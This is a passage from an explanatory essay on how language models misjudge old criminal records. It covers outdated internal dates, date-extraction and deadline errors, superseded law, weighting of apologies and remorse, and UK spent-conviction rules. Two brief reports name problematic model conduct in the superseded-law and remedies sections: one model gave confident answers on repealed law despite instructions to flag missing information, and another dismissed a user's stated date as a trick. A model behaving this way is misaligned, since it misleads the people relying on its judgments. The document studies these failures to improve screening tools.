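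The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked, for example, "As of today, what is the year?" Before instruction tuning, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten such prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After training on examples of instructions and good answers, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added a fixed number to every year in those examples, the model's answer shifted by the same number, in one case to 2223.

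Stating a date in the prompt can therefore change the year a model gives without changing its associative year. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with a year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The year the model gave matched the prompt 94.6% of the time. Its associative year matched only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

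The 1.7% probably exaggerates the problem for an employer, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while an employer with a two-year-old model needs a shift of only two years. The six matches behind that figure must all fall among the twelve years from 2019 to 2030, so the prompt worked about half the time in that range. Other models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both gave the stated year every time, but the associative year matched for 53.3% of the targets in the larger model and 1.1% in the smaller.

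An outdated associative year may make a model treat an old offence as more recent than it is, even when the prompt states the correct date. This is only a hypothesis, because the Stanford study did not test moral judgments. Dana's case gives a reason to doubt it. The study's test finds the point at which a model stops using the past tense, but doesn't measure how long ago 2014 is for that model. Dana's 2014 theft is in the past whether the present is 2024 or 2026, so the tense would be the same.

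The hypothesis is more plausible for events close to the cutoff. The study cites a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana model about events in December 2024. The response placed that date in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. A model with the same fault might treat a 2025 pardon as a future event.

The Stanford team edited OLMo2-1B's weights to move its associative year to within six years of each of eight targets, while its declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. To test directly whether the associative year affects judgments of past offences, researchers could make the same edit to a larger model and ask it to rate the same dated theft before and after. If the ratings changed, the associative year would be the likely cause.

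### What two missing years change

Suppose a background-check company may report an item for seven years, starting in February 2019. The period ends in February 2026, so by December 2026 it has been over for ten months. A model that uses December 2024 as the current date will count only five years and ten months, and calculate that the company can report the item for another fourteen months.

The same mistake causes a smaller error when severity falls gradually. On the exponential curve from the earlier example (J0 = 8, F = 2 and h = 5 years), the severity after ten years is 3.5. If the model reads ten years as eight, the result is 2 + 6 × 2^(−8/5), or about 3.98. The table gives results for other ages and compares this curve with one that drops from 8 to 2 at seven years.

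| True age | Age the model uses | Gradual curve, correct | Gradual curve, mistaken | Step, correct | Step, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 years | 6.55 | 8.00 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 years | 6 years | 3.98 | 4.61 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 years | 8 years | 3.50 | 3.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 years | 28 years | 2.09 | 2.12 | 2 | 2 |

On the gradual curve, undercounting an offence's age by two years matters most if the offence is recent and hardly at all if it is thirty years old. With the step, the undercount matters only if the offence is between seven and nine years old, in which case it restores the full severity. A model that treats its training cutoff as the present always counts too few years, so it makes an old record look worse than it should.

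### Which date belongs to the offence

The file on a single theft may contain several dates. Dana's file could give dates for the theft in March 2014, the conviction and a newspaper article in 2015, and a later court order sealing the record. If a model mistakes the article's date for the date of the theft, it will date the theft about a year too late. The error can be far larger when a prosecution comes late. Oskar Gröning's trial was in the news in 2015, some seventy years after his crimes.

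The closest evidence comes from legal deadlines, which also depend on choosing the right starting event. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) studied time limits in British employment tribunals, which are usually about three months from an event such as a dismissal. A language model extracted the dated events from each judgment, and ordinary code counted the time. With one small model doing the extraction, the final answer was right 98.3% of the time when the system had found the correct starting date, but only 53.8% of the time, close to chance, when it had the wrong one.

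Some of the wrong dates were easy mistakes to make. In one case the system gave the dismissal date claimed by the employee, which the tribunal had rejected. A lawyer who tried the tool on three Dutch and European immigration documents found that it had counted a deadline from the date of a decision, when the deadline legally ran from the date the person was notified. A report of a criminal trial may cause similar errors, since it can give the date a prosecutor alleged, the date the defendant admitted and the date of the hearing.

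Incomplete dates cause another kind of error. A phrase such as "by 31 March" needs a year, and software normally takes the year from the document's date. When Zhyrko and colleagues gave every document the same default date, a text from 1984 ended up with a date in 2020. Similarly, "last March" in an undated copy of a 2015 article about Dana could turn into March 2026.

A search tool may also retrieve an old story as if it were news. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fang and colleagues attached invented publication dates to passages of text without changing their content. Language models that sorted the passages by relevance consistently moved those with newer dates up the list. If a website republished the article about Dana with a 2026 date, the article might rank higher for that reason alone, and a model might then take the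 theft for a recent one. The experiment supports the claim about ranking, but not the claim that a model would misdate the theft.

### Doing the subtraction

The strongest models rarely miscount the time between two known dates. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese statutes and court cases. In 550 of the questions, a model read a case and chose the number of days between two events. GPT-5.4 was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 34.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and 23.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Turning on extended reasoning raised accuracy from 71.8% to almost 99% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 34.7% to 77.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Arithmetic errors are therefore a bigger concern for an employer who uses a small model than for one who uses a large one.

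Deciding whether a time limit has expired is harder, because the model must also know how long the limit is and when it starts. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a strict deadline had ended a legal right in only 59.4% of 180 cases, and in 69.4% with extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash did better, at 77.2%, but extended reasoning slightly lowered its score.

A model can also count correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhyrko and colleagues tested three GPT models on the same seven tribunal rulings. In six of the 21 responses, the model's working showed that a claim was late, but its verdict was that the claim was in time. As in the seven-year example above, the models treated a period that had ended as still running. The answer format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have settled on a verdict first. Seven rulings are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

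If a record uses a non-Gregorian calendar, the model also has to convert the date. In Japan, official documents often number years by the emperor's reign, so ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) tested whether models could add ten years to dates shortly before a change of era. All of the models, including DeepSeek V3, had trouble with the 1912 and 1926 changes. Models built mainly for Japanese did notably better on the 1989 and 2019 changes, which matter for most living people's records.

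### Facts that have changed since

Suppose a court convicted a man in 2015 and an appeal court acquitted him in 2025. A model whose training data end in 2024 can't take the acquittal into account unless someone supplies it. The same is true of a pardon granted after the training data end. Missing news of an acquittal would make a model's judgment too harsh, whereas in the celebrity test by Tsuchida and colleagues, missing news of later scandals made the model's judgments too lenient.

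A model can fail to give a fact even if it dates from before the model's cutoff. The Stanford team's 18 questions covered recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. Before instruction training, two small OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. After instruction training, they declined to answer 54% of the time, and 25% of their responses were current.

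One plausible explanation is that an older answer has had more time to appear in text. Convictions may also get more coverage than acquittals, since newspapers often cover a trial at length and an appeal briefly. A model might then describe a man acquitted on appeal as a convicted criminal, even if his acquittal was in its training data. This remains an inference because the Stanford questions did not include any acquittals or pardons.

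### Superseded law

Legislatures also change the rules on old records, so a model may apply a time limit that no longer exists. Prior and colleagues tested this kind of error with 312 questions about German statutes. A language model first wrote 697, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half of them.

In 115 of the questions, the answer depended on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended. One concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be written and signed, but from January 2025 an email was enough. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24% of the time. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky. Neither model earned full marks for its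 legal reasoning on any question.

The models were instructed to say so if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Someone who asks such a model whether an old conviction still counts may therefore get a confident answer based on a repealed rule.

The other 197 questions required an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. The order was unlawful because the exception for such cases did not take effect until August. A model that applies today's law to a past act may also misjudge whether the act was an offence at all. Working from memory on the questions that involved a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome about half the time, DeepSeek V3.2 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 35%.

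Web search did not reliably fix the problem. Models that used it scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favour current versions of a law. When a system supplied only provisions in force on the date of the facts, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to about 80% on the single-provision questions and ChatGPT-5.2 to 73%, but DeepSeek V3.2 reached only about 50%. On the post-cutoff questions, the same approach brought both tested models to between 83% and 87%.

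Another language model graded all these answers, but its marks agreed well with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in Chinese law. They asked eight models which version of a statute was in force on a given date, and none was right more than 61% of the time. In most errors, the model named the right statute but the wrong version.

### What helps

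The simplest remedy is to state today's date in the prompt. This usually, but not always, changes the year a model gives when asked. In the Stanford study, models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families gave the stated year for between 23% and 100% of the targets. The study also cites a November 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a model that rejected his statement that it was 2025 and treated it as a trick. An employer should so check that its own model uses the stated date.

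The position and wording of the date may matter too. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date, for example to describe Twitter as it was in 2015. The answers included fewer later facts when the date came before the question than when it came after. "Use only information available before" a date also worked better than "Assume today is" that date. Their models had to ignore things they had learned, whereas a model judging Dana has to accept a date later than its training data. The results are a reason to put the date first, but they don't show how much difference that would make in Dana's case.

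A long conversation may need more than one date. Das (2026) notes in *TIME* that unless someone states the time, models typically treat a reply after two seconds the same as one after two weeks. If a recruiter reopened a year-old chat about Dana, the date at the top would be a year out of date. Das trained four Qwen3 models to use a timestamp on each message, and all four improved on a test of 77 dialogues. The training also taught the models when to pause and reason, so the timestamps may not explain all of the improvement.

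Supplying the interval, as in "theft in March 2014, twelve years and nine months before today", also means the model doesn't have to calculate it. If an outdated associative year does affect judgments, this wording might reduce its effect, but none of these studies compared a model's judgments with and without a supplied interval. The original date should stay in the prompt, because Zhyrko and colleagues cite research in which models were much worse at putting events in order when relative expressions replaced explicit dates.

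Software has to calculate that interval, and the evidence on this step is more direct. Given the correct facts, Zhyrko and colleagues' code solved all 210 invented date problems, including ones with leap years and chains of deadlines. They then made 427 versions of the tribunal cases by moving the starting date back and forth across the deadline. On the 286 versions that both methods answered, extraction by a model followed by code was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the same model answered directly. But the combined method gave no answer on a third of the versions, and if those count as errors, it was slightly less accurate overall (60.4% against 64.6%). All 427 versions came from seven cases, so the comparison rests on few independent examples.

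Most of the remaining failures came from difficulty finding the right dates in a long legal text. A background report that lists the dates of the offence, the conviction and the end of the sentence in separate labelled fields would avoid much of this difficulty, but a model reading a newspaper article about Dana would still have to find the dates in the text.

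## Apology and remorse

Dana apologised for the theft and repaid the money, but the dates in a file don't show this, even when each is in the right field. A model that reads about the apology and repayment could blame her less or predict a lower risk. It could also treat the apology as proof that she stole, which would matter a great deal if her guilt were still in doubt.

### The parts of an apology

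Dana's letter to her old employer could have had up to five parts, each with its own weakness.

| Part | What Dana might write | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | "I took the money, and nobody made me." | It is evidence against her if her guilt is still in dispute |
| Regret | "I am ashamed of what I did to you." | Anyone can write it, whatever they feel |
| Explanation | "I was behind on my rent." | It may read as an excuse |
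| Repair | "I have paid back every cent." | A person with no money can't do it |
| Promise | "I will never steal again." | Only later conduct can confirm it |

*Apologies; Words of Magic*, by Kirchhoff and colleagues, cites a typology that separates apologies from excuses, justifications and denials. Someone who makes an excuse admits the act but not full responsibility for it, while someone who justifies the act claims it wasn't wrong. Dana's remark about her rent could be a plain account of her motive or the start of an excuse, and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the letter.

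The new employer's software will probably never receive that letter. Dana's 2026 application may include a sentence saying that she apologised, but this is a claim about an apology, made to someone she never wronged. A receipt or court record could confirm the repayment, but the model would usually have only her word for the rest.

### How people respond to apologies

In *The Road to Forgiveness*, Fehr, Gelfand and Nag (2010) combined 175 studies of one person forgiving another, with 26,006 participants in total. Apology correlated with forgiveness at 0.42, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in forgiveness. Forgiveness correlated slightly more strongly with the offender's intent to do harm (−0.49) and the victim's empathy for the offender (0.51).

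*Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a synthesis of 87 journal articles, concluded that apologies promote forgiveness. It included experiments as well as correlational studies. A correlation alone doesn't show that the apology caused the forgiveness, since offenders may apologise more readily to people who are likely to forgive them.

It is harder to say which part of an apology produces its effect. Fehr and Gelfand (2010) note that researchers have typically compared a simple "I'm sorry" with no apology, without testing the components.

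Repair is the part of making amends with the best separate evidence. *Apology, Restitution, and Forgiveness After Psychological Contract Breach* describes three experiments about an organisation that broke a promise of financial aid. An apology or restitution alone made people more likely to forgive, but restitution worked better. Szanton and colleagues (2025) studied responses to prejudiced behaviour and likewise concluded that reparation was particularly important, though a good response also needed an apology.

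Part of the reason may be that the repayment cost Dana money, while expressing shame required very little of her. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) cites a study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people considered an apology more sincere when it had cost the offender more.

Apologies can also reduce forgiveness. Irwin and colleagues (2014) describe research by Struthers and colleagues (2008) in which offering no explanation could produce more forgiveness than an apology. The apology may have signalled that the offender acted on purpose, whereas silence left the victim unsure.

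Most of this research is about whether victims forgive. Dana's next employer has no injury to forgive, so an apology that satisfied her old employer might have little effect on the new one.

### Remorse before a verdict

An admission is most dangerous to the person making it while guilt is in dispute. JuryBench, Wu's test of simulated jurors, covers only that situation. Each of its 500 invented cases has two versions of the defendant, with contrasting backgrounds, and each defendant makes a statement of about 15 sentences. The simulated jurors decided every case with and without the statement, choosing either "not guilty" or the most serious charge they thought proven. A legal expert had scored the charges from 0 (not guilty) to 15, with felonies above 5. Wu reports 432,000 decisions from 20 models. (The full design would give 480,000.)

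Wu calculated the statement effect by subtracting the severity with the statement from the severity without it, so a positive number means the statement helped the defendant. The average was negative for 15 of the 20 models. The table gives five examples, including the highest and the lowest.

| Model | Average statement effect | Verdict less severe | Verdict more severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
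| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

These averages measure the effect of the whole statement. To isolate remorse, Wu had a practising lawyer rate each statement from 1 to 5 for remorse and for emotional force, then estimated how strongly each rating, and the political fit between juror and defendant, was associated with a change in severity. Higher remorse was associated with milder verdicts in a sizable minority of models, including DeepSeek V4 and Gemini, and with harsher verdicts in a few, including Grok. It made no clear difference in half of the models. Political fit had a more consistent effect than remorse.

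For the same model, making a statement and expressing more remorse in it can have opposite effects. Statements helped defendants on average with Grok's simulated jurors, but more remorseful statements helped less. DeepSeek's jurors became harsher after hearing a statement, but less so when it expressed more remorse. A lawyer who chose a model by its average statement effect could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether the client should apologize.

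Some of the written reasons mention an admission. In a bribery case, a simulated juror run on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the defendant guilty only when his statement was included, citing "his own admission" among other evidence. These reasons are weak evidence of what caused a verdict, partly because Wu had the models regenerate any decision that didn't match its stated reason.

In a small check, twelve Americans without legal training reacted similarly when they judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. Their verdicts became more severe by 0.29 on average, and verdicts tended to be harsher when the statement showed more remorse. When participants chose a more serious charge, their most common reason was that remorse showed guilt. Wu also cites earlier research on human jurors and on remorse in court, including Corwin and colleagues (2012) and Proeve (2023), to support the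 view that a defendant's statement can help or harm them.

Remorse may work better in combination with emotional force. When Wu added terms combining remorse and emotion to the analysis, statements that were both remorseful and emotional were associated with milder verdicts in nearly every model, while remorse by itself was mostly associated with harsher ones. However, in Wu's formula, the figure for remorse by itself describes a statement with an emotion rating of zero, which no statement could receive because the lawyer's scale started at 1.

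JuryBench has little bearing on Dana's case, because a court has already settled her guilt. Its defendants were still contesting their guilt, so remorse could count both as a reason for mercy and as a confession. A model might treat the same statement of remorse as a confession before a conviction and as a reason for leniency afterwards.

The statements also mixed remorse with a defence. Wu had GPT-5.4 write them to win an acquittal, using justification, emotional appeal, remorse or some combination. In one case, a woman who stabbed her partner tells the jury, "I am sorry beyond words, but I did not plan this." If the more remorseful statements tended to contain weaker defences, harsher verdicts might reflect those defences rather than the remorse. Testing this would require statements that differ only in remorse.

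### Remorse during the act

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, came closer to changing only the emotion. They took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had GPT-5.1 add a short phrase naming a positive or negative emotion. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

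Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, but remorse was an exception. In a second set of situations, where most people agree about the norm, "feeling remorse" raised the average rating by 1.79 points with Qwen3-30B and by 0.76 with Llama-3.3-70B.

Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the situations. They report that people did not show the models' systematic shifts, which is true for positive and negative emotions as groups. But remorse, the emotion that matters most for Dana, raised the ratings of all four people, as it did the models' ratings. Although four raters are very few, the result is no evidence that models are unusually easy to sway with remorse.

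The instructions may have enlarged the shifts. The rating prompt showed a model all three versions of a situation together and asked it to consider how much the emotion changed the acceptability. The ratings might have differed less if the model had seen each version separately.

In these sentences the person feels remorse while acting, whereas Dana's came later. Someone who feels bad about buying a puppy and buys it anyway may be reluctant or torn, which could make the act seem a little better. Dana's apology in 2015 might be a reason to blame her less today, but it can't make the 2014 theft more acceptable. If a model rated the theft itself as more acceptable after reading the apology, its output would look more like excusing than forgiving. Researchers should therefore ask separately about the act, the person and the decision.

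### Cheap words

An apology helps an employer predict someone's behaviour only if people who apologise go on to act differently. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested this with language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (acting selfishly), although both would do better if both cooperated. They told two copies of the same model how an earlier round had ended, let each apologise, and then recorded its next move. Apologies that carried no penalty didn't reliably predict cooperation. When Mistral Large 3 apologised after cooperating with an opponent that had defected, and had no information about earlier rounds, both copies then defected in all 30 trials. After defecting, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of its opponent's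 penalty points. When a copy that had defected against a cooperating opponent did this, both copies cooperated next in all 29 cases with GPT-5.5 and all eight with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in only three of 14 with Claude and one of 30 with Mistral. The models chose when to apologise and take penalty points, so these figures don't show that taking the points caused the cooperation.

Emotional wording can affect a model's judgment even when it adds no relevant fact. Saim and Jiang also tested groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding the same negative emotion to all four claims should not change which pair seems more reasonable, but it reversed the order in 20% of the groups with Llama-3.1-8B and 3% with GPT-5.1. An employer using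 a small model therefore has more reason to worry about applicants who choose their words for effect.

Applicants can now have a language model write their apologies. In February 2026, a court in Christchurch, New Zealand, was sentencing a woman who had pleaded guilty to arson and other offences, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026). She had supplied two letters of apology, one for the judge and one for her victims. The judge asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse and got nearly the same text. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that he wasn't criticising her use of AI, but said a computer-generated letter did little to show that her remorse was genuine. He reduced her sentence by 5% for remorse; her lawyer had asked for 10%.

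The match shows where the text came from but not what the woman felt, since a person who is truly sorry may also write badly and want help. This was difficult for the judge because he would probably have received the same letter whether or not she was sorry.

Free writing tools can make a well-written apology weaker evidence of change, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the applicants with an old theft conviction have really changed. If 90% of those who have changed send a well-written apology, and only 30% of the others do, then 75% of the people who send one have changed. If free writing tools lead 80% of the others to send one, that share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% among all applicants. Repayment is harder to fake. If 60% of those who have changed repay their victims and 15% of the others do, then 80% of the people who repay have changed. But some people who have changed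 have no money to repay, so a fair test would compare what someone repaid with what they could afford.

An apology letter may matter to the person who receives it even if it is useless as evidence. Justia Verdict's *Forced Apologies* (2023) describes research on restorative justice, in which offenders answer to their victims for the harm they caused. Victims were more satisfied when they believed an apology was sincere, but they also valued forced apologies. That is not a reason for an employer's software to give credit for an insincere apology, because the software is not a victim.

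Judging the quality of an apology also favours people who write well. In the hiring experiment by Chen and Xiao described earlier, rewriting a résumé without changing its evidence reversed more than a quarter of the comparisons between candidates. A letter of remorse leaves even more room for style. Dana's "I took it, I paid it back, I was wrong" admits the act, mentions repayment and acknowledges that it was wrong, but a model might score it below two paragraphs about shame and personal growth.

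Culture may add to the difference. Saim and Jiang used only English material and warn that the links between emotions and moral judgments may differ elsewhere. Someone raised to think it undignified to describe private feelings to a stranger might mention only the repayment. In JuryBench, some simulated jurors also seemed to judge a defendant's sincerity by background. One juror, whose politics opposed the defendant's, complained that the defendant had talked about his privileged status "rather than genuine remorse". To find out how common this is, researchers would need to attribute the same apology to people of different backgrounds, but each defendant in JuryBench has a different statement.

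### People with nothing to confess

A wrongly convicted person can't truthfully show remorse for the crime. Suppose Dana was convicted of a theft she didn't commit, and the audit that would have cleared her never took place. If a model rates a convicted thief at 6 without an apology and at a more lenient 4 with one, Dana gets a 6 if she is honest and can get a 4 by falsely confessing. She could say she is sorry the firm lost money, but without an admission this might read as an attempt to avoid responsibility.

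Calling the lower score a reward for apologising doesn't remove the problem, because in a forecast any credit for apologising must come with a penalty for not apologising. Suppose 4% of people with an old theft conviction steal again, and the rate among the 60% who apologised is 3%. The rate among the other 40% must then be 5.5%. An accurate model would give everyone who didn't apologise a higher risk than average, including an innocent person, even though she may be no more likely to steal than an applicant without a record.

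None of the model experiments described above included a wrongly convicted person. A model can't reliably identify such people from a file, because guilty people also deny their crimes. It can treat a missing apology as missing information unless evidence shows that the person had a chance to apologise and refused. Even a refusal shows very little if the person has always maintained her innocence. An employer who adopts this rule accepts slightly less accurate forecasts overall to avoid pressing innocent people into false confessions.

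### When an apology should count

Whether Dana's apology should earn her a reduction depends on what the employer is asking. If the question is how much blame she still deserves, what she did for her old employer matters most. Douglas argued that a wrongdoer who never makes amends keeps committing new wrongs. Dana's repayment ended that series of wrongs, and her apology gave the victim an acknowledgement that money couldn't. A moving description of the repayment and apology in her 2026 cover letter doesn't add to the amends she made.

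If the question is whether Dana will steal again, an apology should count only as far as it predicts her behaviour. The waiting-time studies used arrest and conviction records, which don't show who apologised, so they don't measure how well an apology predicts reoffending. Without that measurement, a large reduction for an apology would be a guess. Dana's conduct since the theft also gives an employer better evidence than an apology does.

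Dana deserves more credit for repaying the victim by choice than under a court order, though the money helps the victim either way. An apology she made before anyone caught her would be better evidence of remorse than one she made the week before sentencing. A screening tool would need these details, but a background report is unlikely to contain them.

Courts and researchers don't always separate apology from making amends. In China, a court can grant probation for a sentence of three years or less only if there is evidence of remorse, among other conditions. Judges are supposed to consider compensation, expressions of remorse and whether the offender has obtained forgiveness, according to *Incorporating Legal Logic into Deep Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a man who stabbed someone over an unpaid debt surrendered, confessed, paid for all the victim's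 losses and obtained his written forgiveness. He received three years' probation.

A victim may agree to forgive an offender in return for compensation, so treating compensation and forgiveness as separate factors can count one event twice. An offender too poor to pay could then receive credit for neither. Wang and colleagues trained software to predict probation from 33 such factors and the facts of the case. They took the factors from the written judgments, where a judge who had already decided to be lenient might have listed every available reason. The software could therefore learn how judges justify probation without learning whether any factor shows remorse.

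An evaluation can also fail to separate remorse from other reasons for leniency. *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests Chinese court judgments written by models, includes one item on mitigating circumstances. The item is marked true if the judgment recognises any reason for leniency, such as surrender, confession, remorse, restitution, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. A judgment that gives credit for a single sentence of regret therefore gets the same mark on this item as one that gives credit for full repayment.

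### Separating words from repair

A vignette experiment could measure the effects of apology and repayment separately. It should describe a theft that Dana has admitted and been convicted of, so that an apology can't serve as evidence of guilt. In the simplest design, there are four versions, in which Dana only apologised, only repaid, did both or did neither. A neutral sentence would replace each missing fact to keep the length the same. In separate conversations, the model would rate how much she is to blame, predict her risk of reoffending and decide whether to interview her.

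Suppose the average blame rating were 6.0 when Dana neither apologized nor repaid the money, 5.5 when she only apologized, 4.5 when she only repaid it, and 3.5 when she did both. The apology would lower the rating by half a point if she kept the money and by a full point if she returned it. It is defensible for an apology to count for more when it comes with repayment. If the apology lowered the rating by two points whether or not she repaid the money, the model would be easy to manipulate.

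Researchers could then vary the five parts of the apology separately. Including or leaving out each part gives 32 versions. Ten wordings of each version and 20 calls per wording would produce 6,400 answers from one model. Some wordings should be fluent, some plain and some in the English of a second-language writer, all with the same facts. Another version could state that Dana had used a model to draft the letter.

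A separate comparison would test whether remorse backfires because the model treats it as a confession. The model would read the same words of regret twice, once from a defendant awaiting a verdict and once from the same person after conviction. If the words made the judgment harsher before the verdict and milder after it, that would support the explanation. If they made it harsher both times, something else would be responsible, such as a tendency to regard remorse as a performance. Another version could have the defendant maintain her innocence after conviction, to measure how much refusing to apologise counts against her.

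The experiment should also vary the age of the theft, because an apology could change the discount curve in several ways. It could lower the starting severity, lower the floor, or make the severity fall faster. The table applies these possible effects to the earlier exponential curve (J0 = 8, F = 2 and h = 5 years), using a starting severity of 6, a floor of 1 and a half-life of 2.5 years, respectively.

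| Elapsed time | No apology | Lower start | Lower floor | Shorter half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 30 years | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A test using only a recent theft would detect the lower start but miss the other two effects. Thirty years after the theft, only the lower floor would still make a noticeable difference. None of the studies of remorse in models varied the age of the offence, so it is unknown whether an apology from 2015 would still help Dana in 2026, or whether time would already have removed most of the blame the apology could remove.

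## Expunged and spent convictions, and proof of reform

When someone has only apologized for a past theft, each new employer can decide how much it still matters. Official clearance partly removes that choice by limiting who can see a conviction or what they may do with it.

### What each form of clearance forbids

Expungement, in the strict sense, destroys a record. Sealing preserves the record but closes it to most people, though police and courts can usually still see it. American states don't use the two words consistently, so the wording of the statute matters more than which term it uses. A head of state, a governor or a legislature can grant a pardon, which can lift the legal effects of a conviction without removing the record. In UK law, a conviction becomes spent after a set period, after which most employers may not ask about it or act on it. None of these normally means that the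 person was innocent.

| Form | What remains | What a screening model should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Expungement | Nothing, or a file that officials treat as destroyed | Nothing |
| Sealing | The record, open to a few permitted users | Nothing, unless the employer is one of those users |
| Pardon | Often the record, with a note of the pardon | The conviction and the pardon together, or neither |
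| Spent conviction | The police record | Nothing, unless the job is a legal exception |

A law that took effect in England and Wales on 16 November 2026 separates a pardon from the removal of a record. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Automatically Pardons Women Prosecuted for Abortions, Erases Criminal Records* (2026), it automatically pardons women with a conviction or caution for ending their own pregnancies. Under separate rules, police and courts must delete the details they can find. Those rules also cover women whom the police investigated but never charged, who receive no pardon. Officials can't completely erase court records, which are public, so they annotate the entry and treat it as deleted. A clerk can follow the annotation by not passing the entry on, but a language model that receives the annotated entry has already read it.

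### Spent convictions in England and Wales

The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 sets when a conviction becomes spent. After that date, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 and the Exceptions Order*, the law treats the person as if she had never been convicted. She does not have to mention the conviction when she applies for most jobs, for housing or for insurance. An employer may not dismiss her or refuse to hire her because of it, unless an exception applies.

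Parliament shortened many of the periods with effect from 28 October 2023. The table gives the main ones for adults, which the government's *Rehabilitation Periods* still listed in mid-2026. The last column is for a case in which an English court convicted and sentenced Dana on 1 June 2015.

| Sentence | When the conviction becomes spent | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 12 months after conviction | June 2016 |
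| Custody of one year or less | 12 months after the sentence ends | December 2016, after six months' custody |
| Custody of more than one year and up to four | 4 years after the sentence ends | June 2021, after a two-year sentence |
| Custody of more than four years | 7 years after the sentence ends | June 2027, after a five-year sentence |
| Life, or more than four years for a listed violent, sexual or terrorist offence | Never | Does not apply |

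A sentence ends only when any period on licence (supervised release) is over. A suspended sentence counts by its length, as if the person had served it.

The period therefore starts at the conviction or the end of the sentence, not at the offence. A model that correctly calculates twelve years and nine months since the theft is still measuring the wrong interval for this purpose. It would also need the sentence, which a newspaper article about the theft might not give.

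These rules discount past convictions in steps that don't closely follow the risk of reoffending. A fine becomes spent after a year, but if the extra risk after a property offence halves about every 2.4 years, as the New York figures roughly suggested, about three-quarters of it would remain at that point. Parliament has accepted some risk so that people can return to work. In January 2026, while presenting a change to the list of exceptions, the justice minister Lord Timpson told the House of Lords that the Act's purpose was to ensure that people "are not defined for ever by their past" (Parallel Parliament, *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 (Exceptions) (Amendment) (England and Wales) Order 2025*, 2026).

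A new conviction can delay the date on which an earlier one becomes spent. In one of the government's examples, Sandra receives four months in custody for theft in May 2015, and the conviction would become spent in September 2016. In February 2016 a court convicts her of battery and gives her a three-month suspended sentence. Both convictions then stay unspent until 1 May 2017. But a new conviction doesn't affect one that is already spent. In another example, Ranjit's fraud conviction became spent in August 2016, and it stays spent when he is convicted again six months later. A model might predict Ranjit's behaviour better if it reconsidered the old fraud after the new offence, but an employer who used that prediction would be relying on a spent conviction.

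The exceptions cover sensitive work, such as jobs with children, in law enforcement and in parts of finance. The guidance's summary of the list includes chartered and certified accountants but not bookkeepers. Even for most listed jobs, an adult no longer has to disclose a conviction after eleven years if it brought no custodial sentence and wasn't for a specified offence, meaning a serious one involving sex, violence or the safety of vulnerable people. If Dana was fined for the theft in 2015, she could apply to be a chartered accountant in December 2026 without mentioning it, but if she was sentenced to six months in prison, she would have to disclose it however old it was. The same screening tool would need different rules for the same theft depending on the vacancy.

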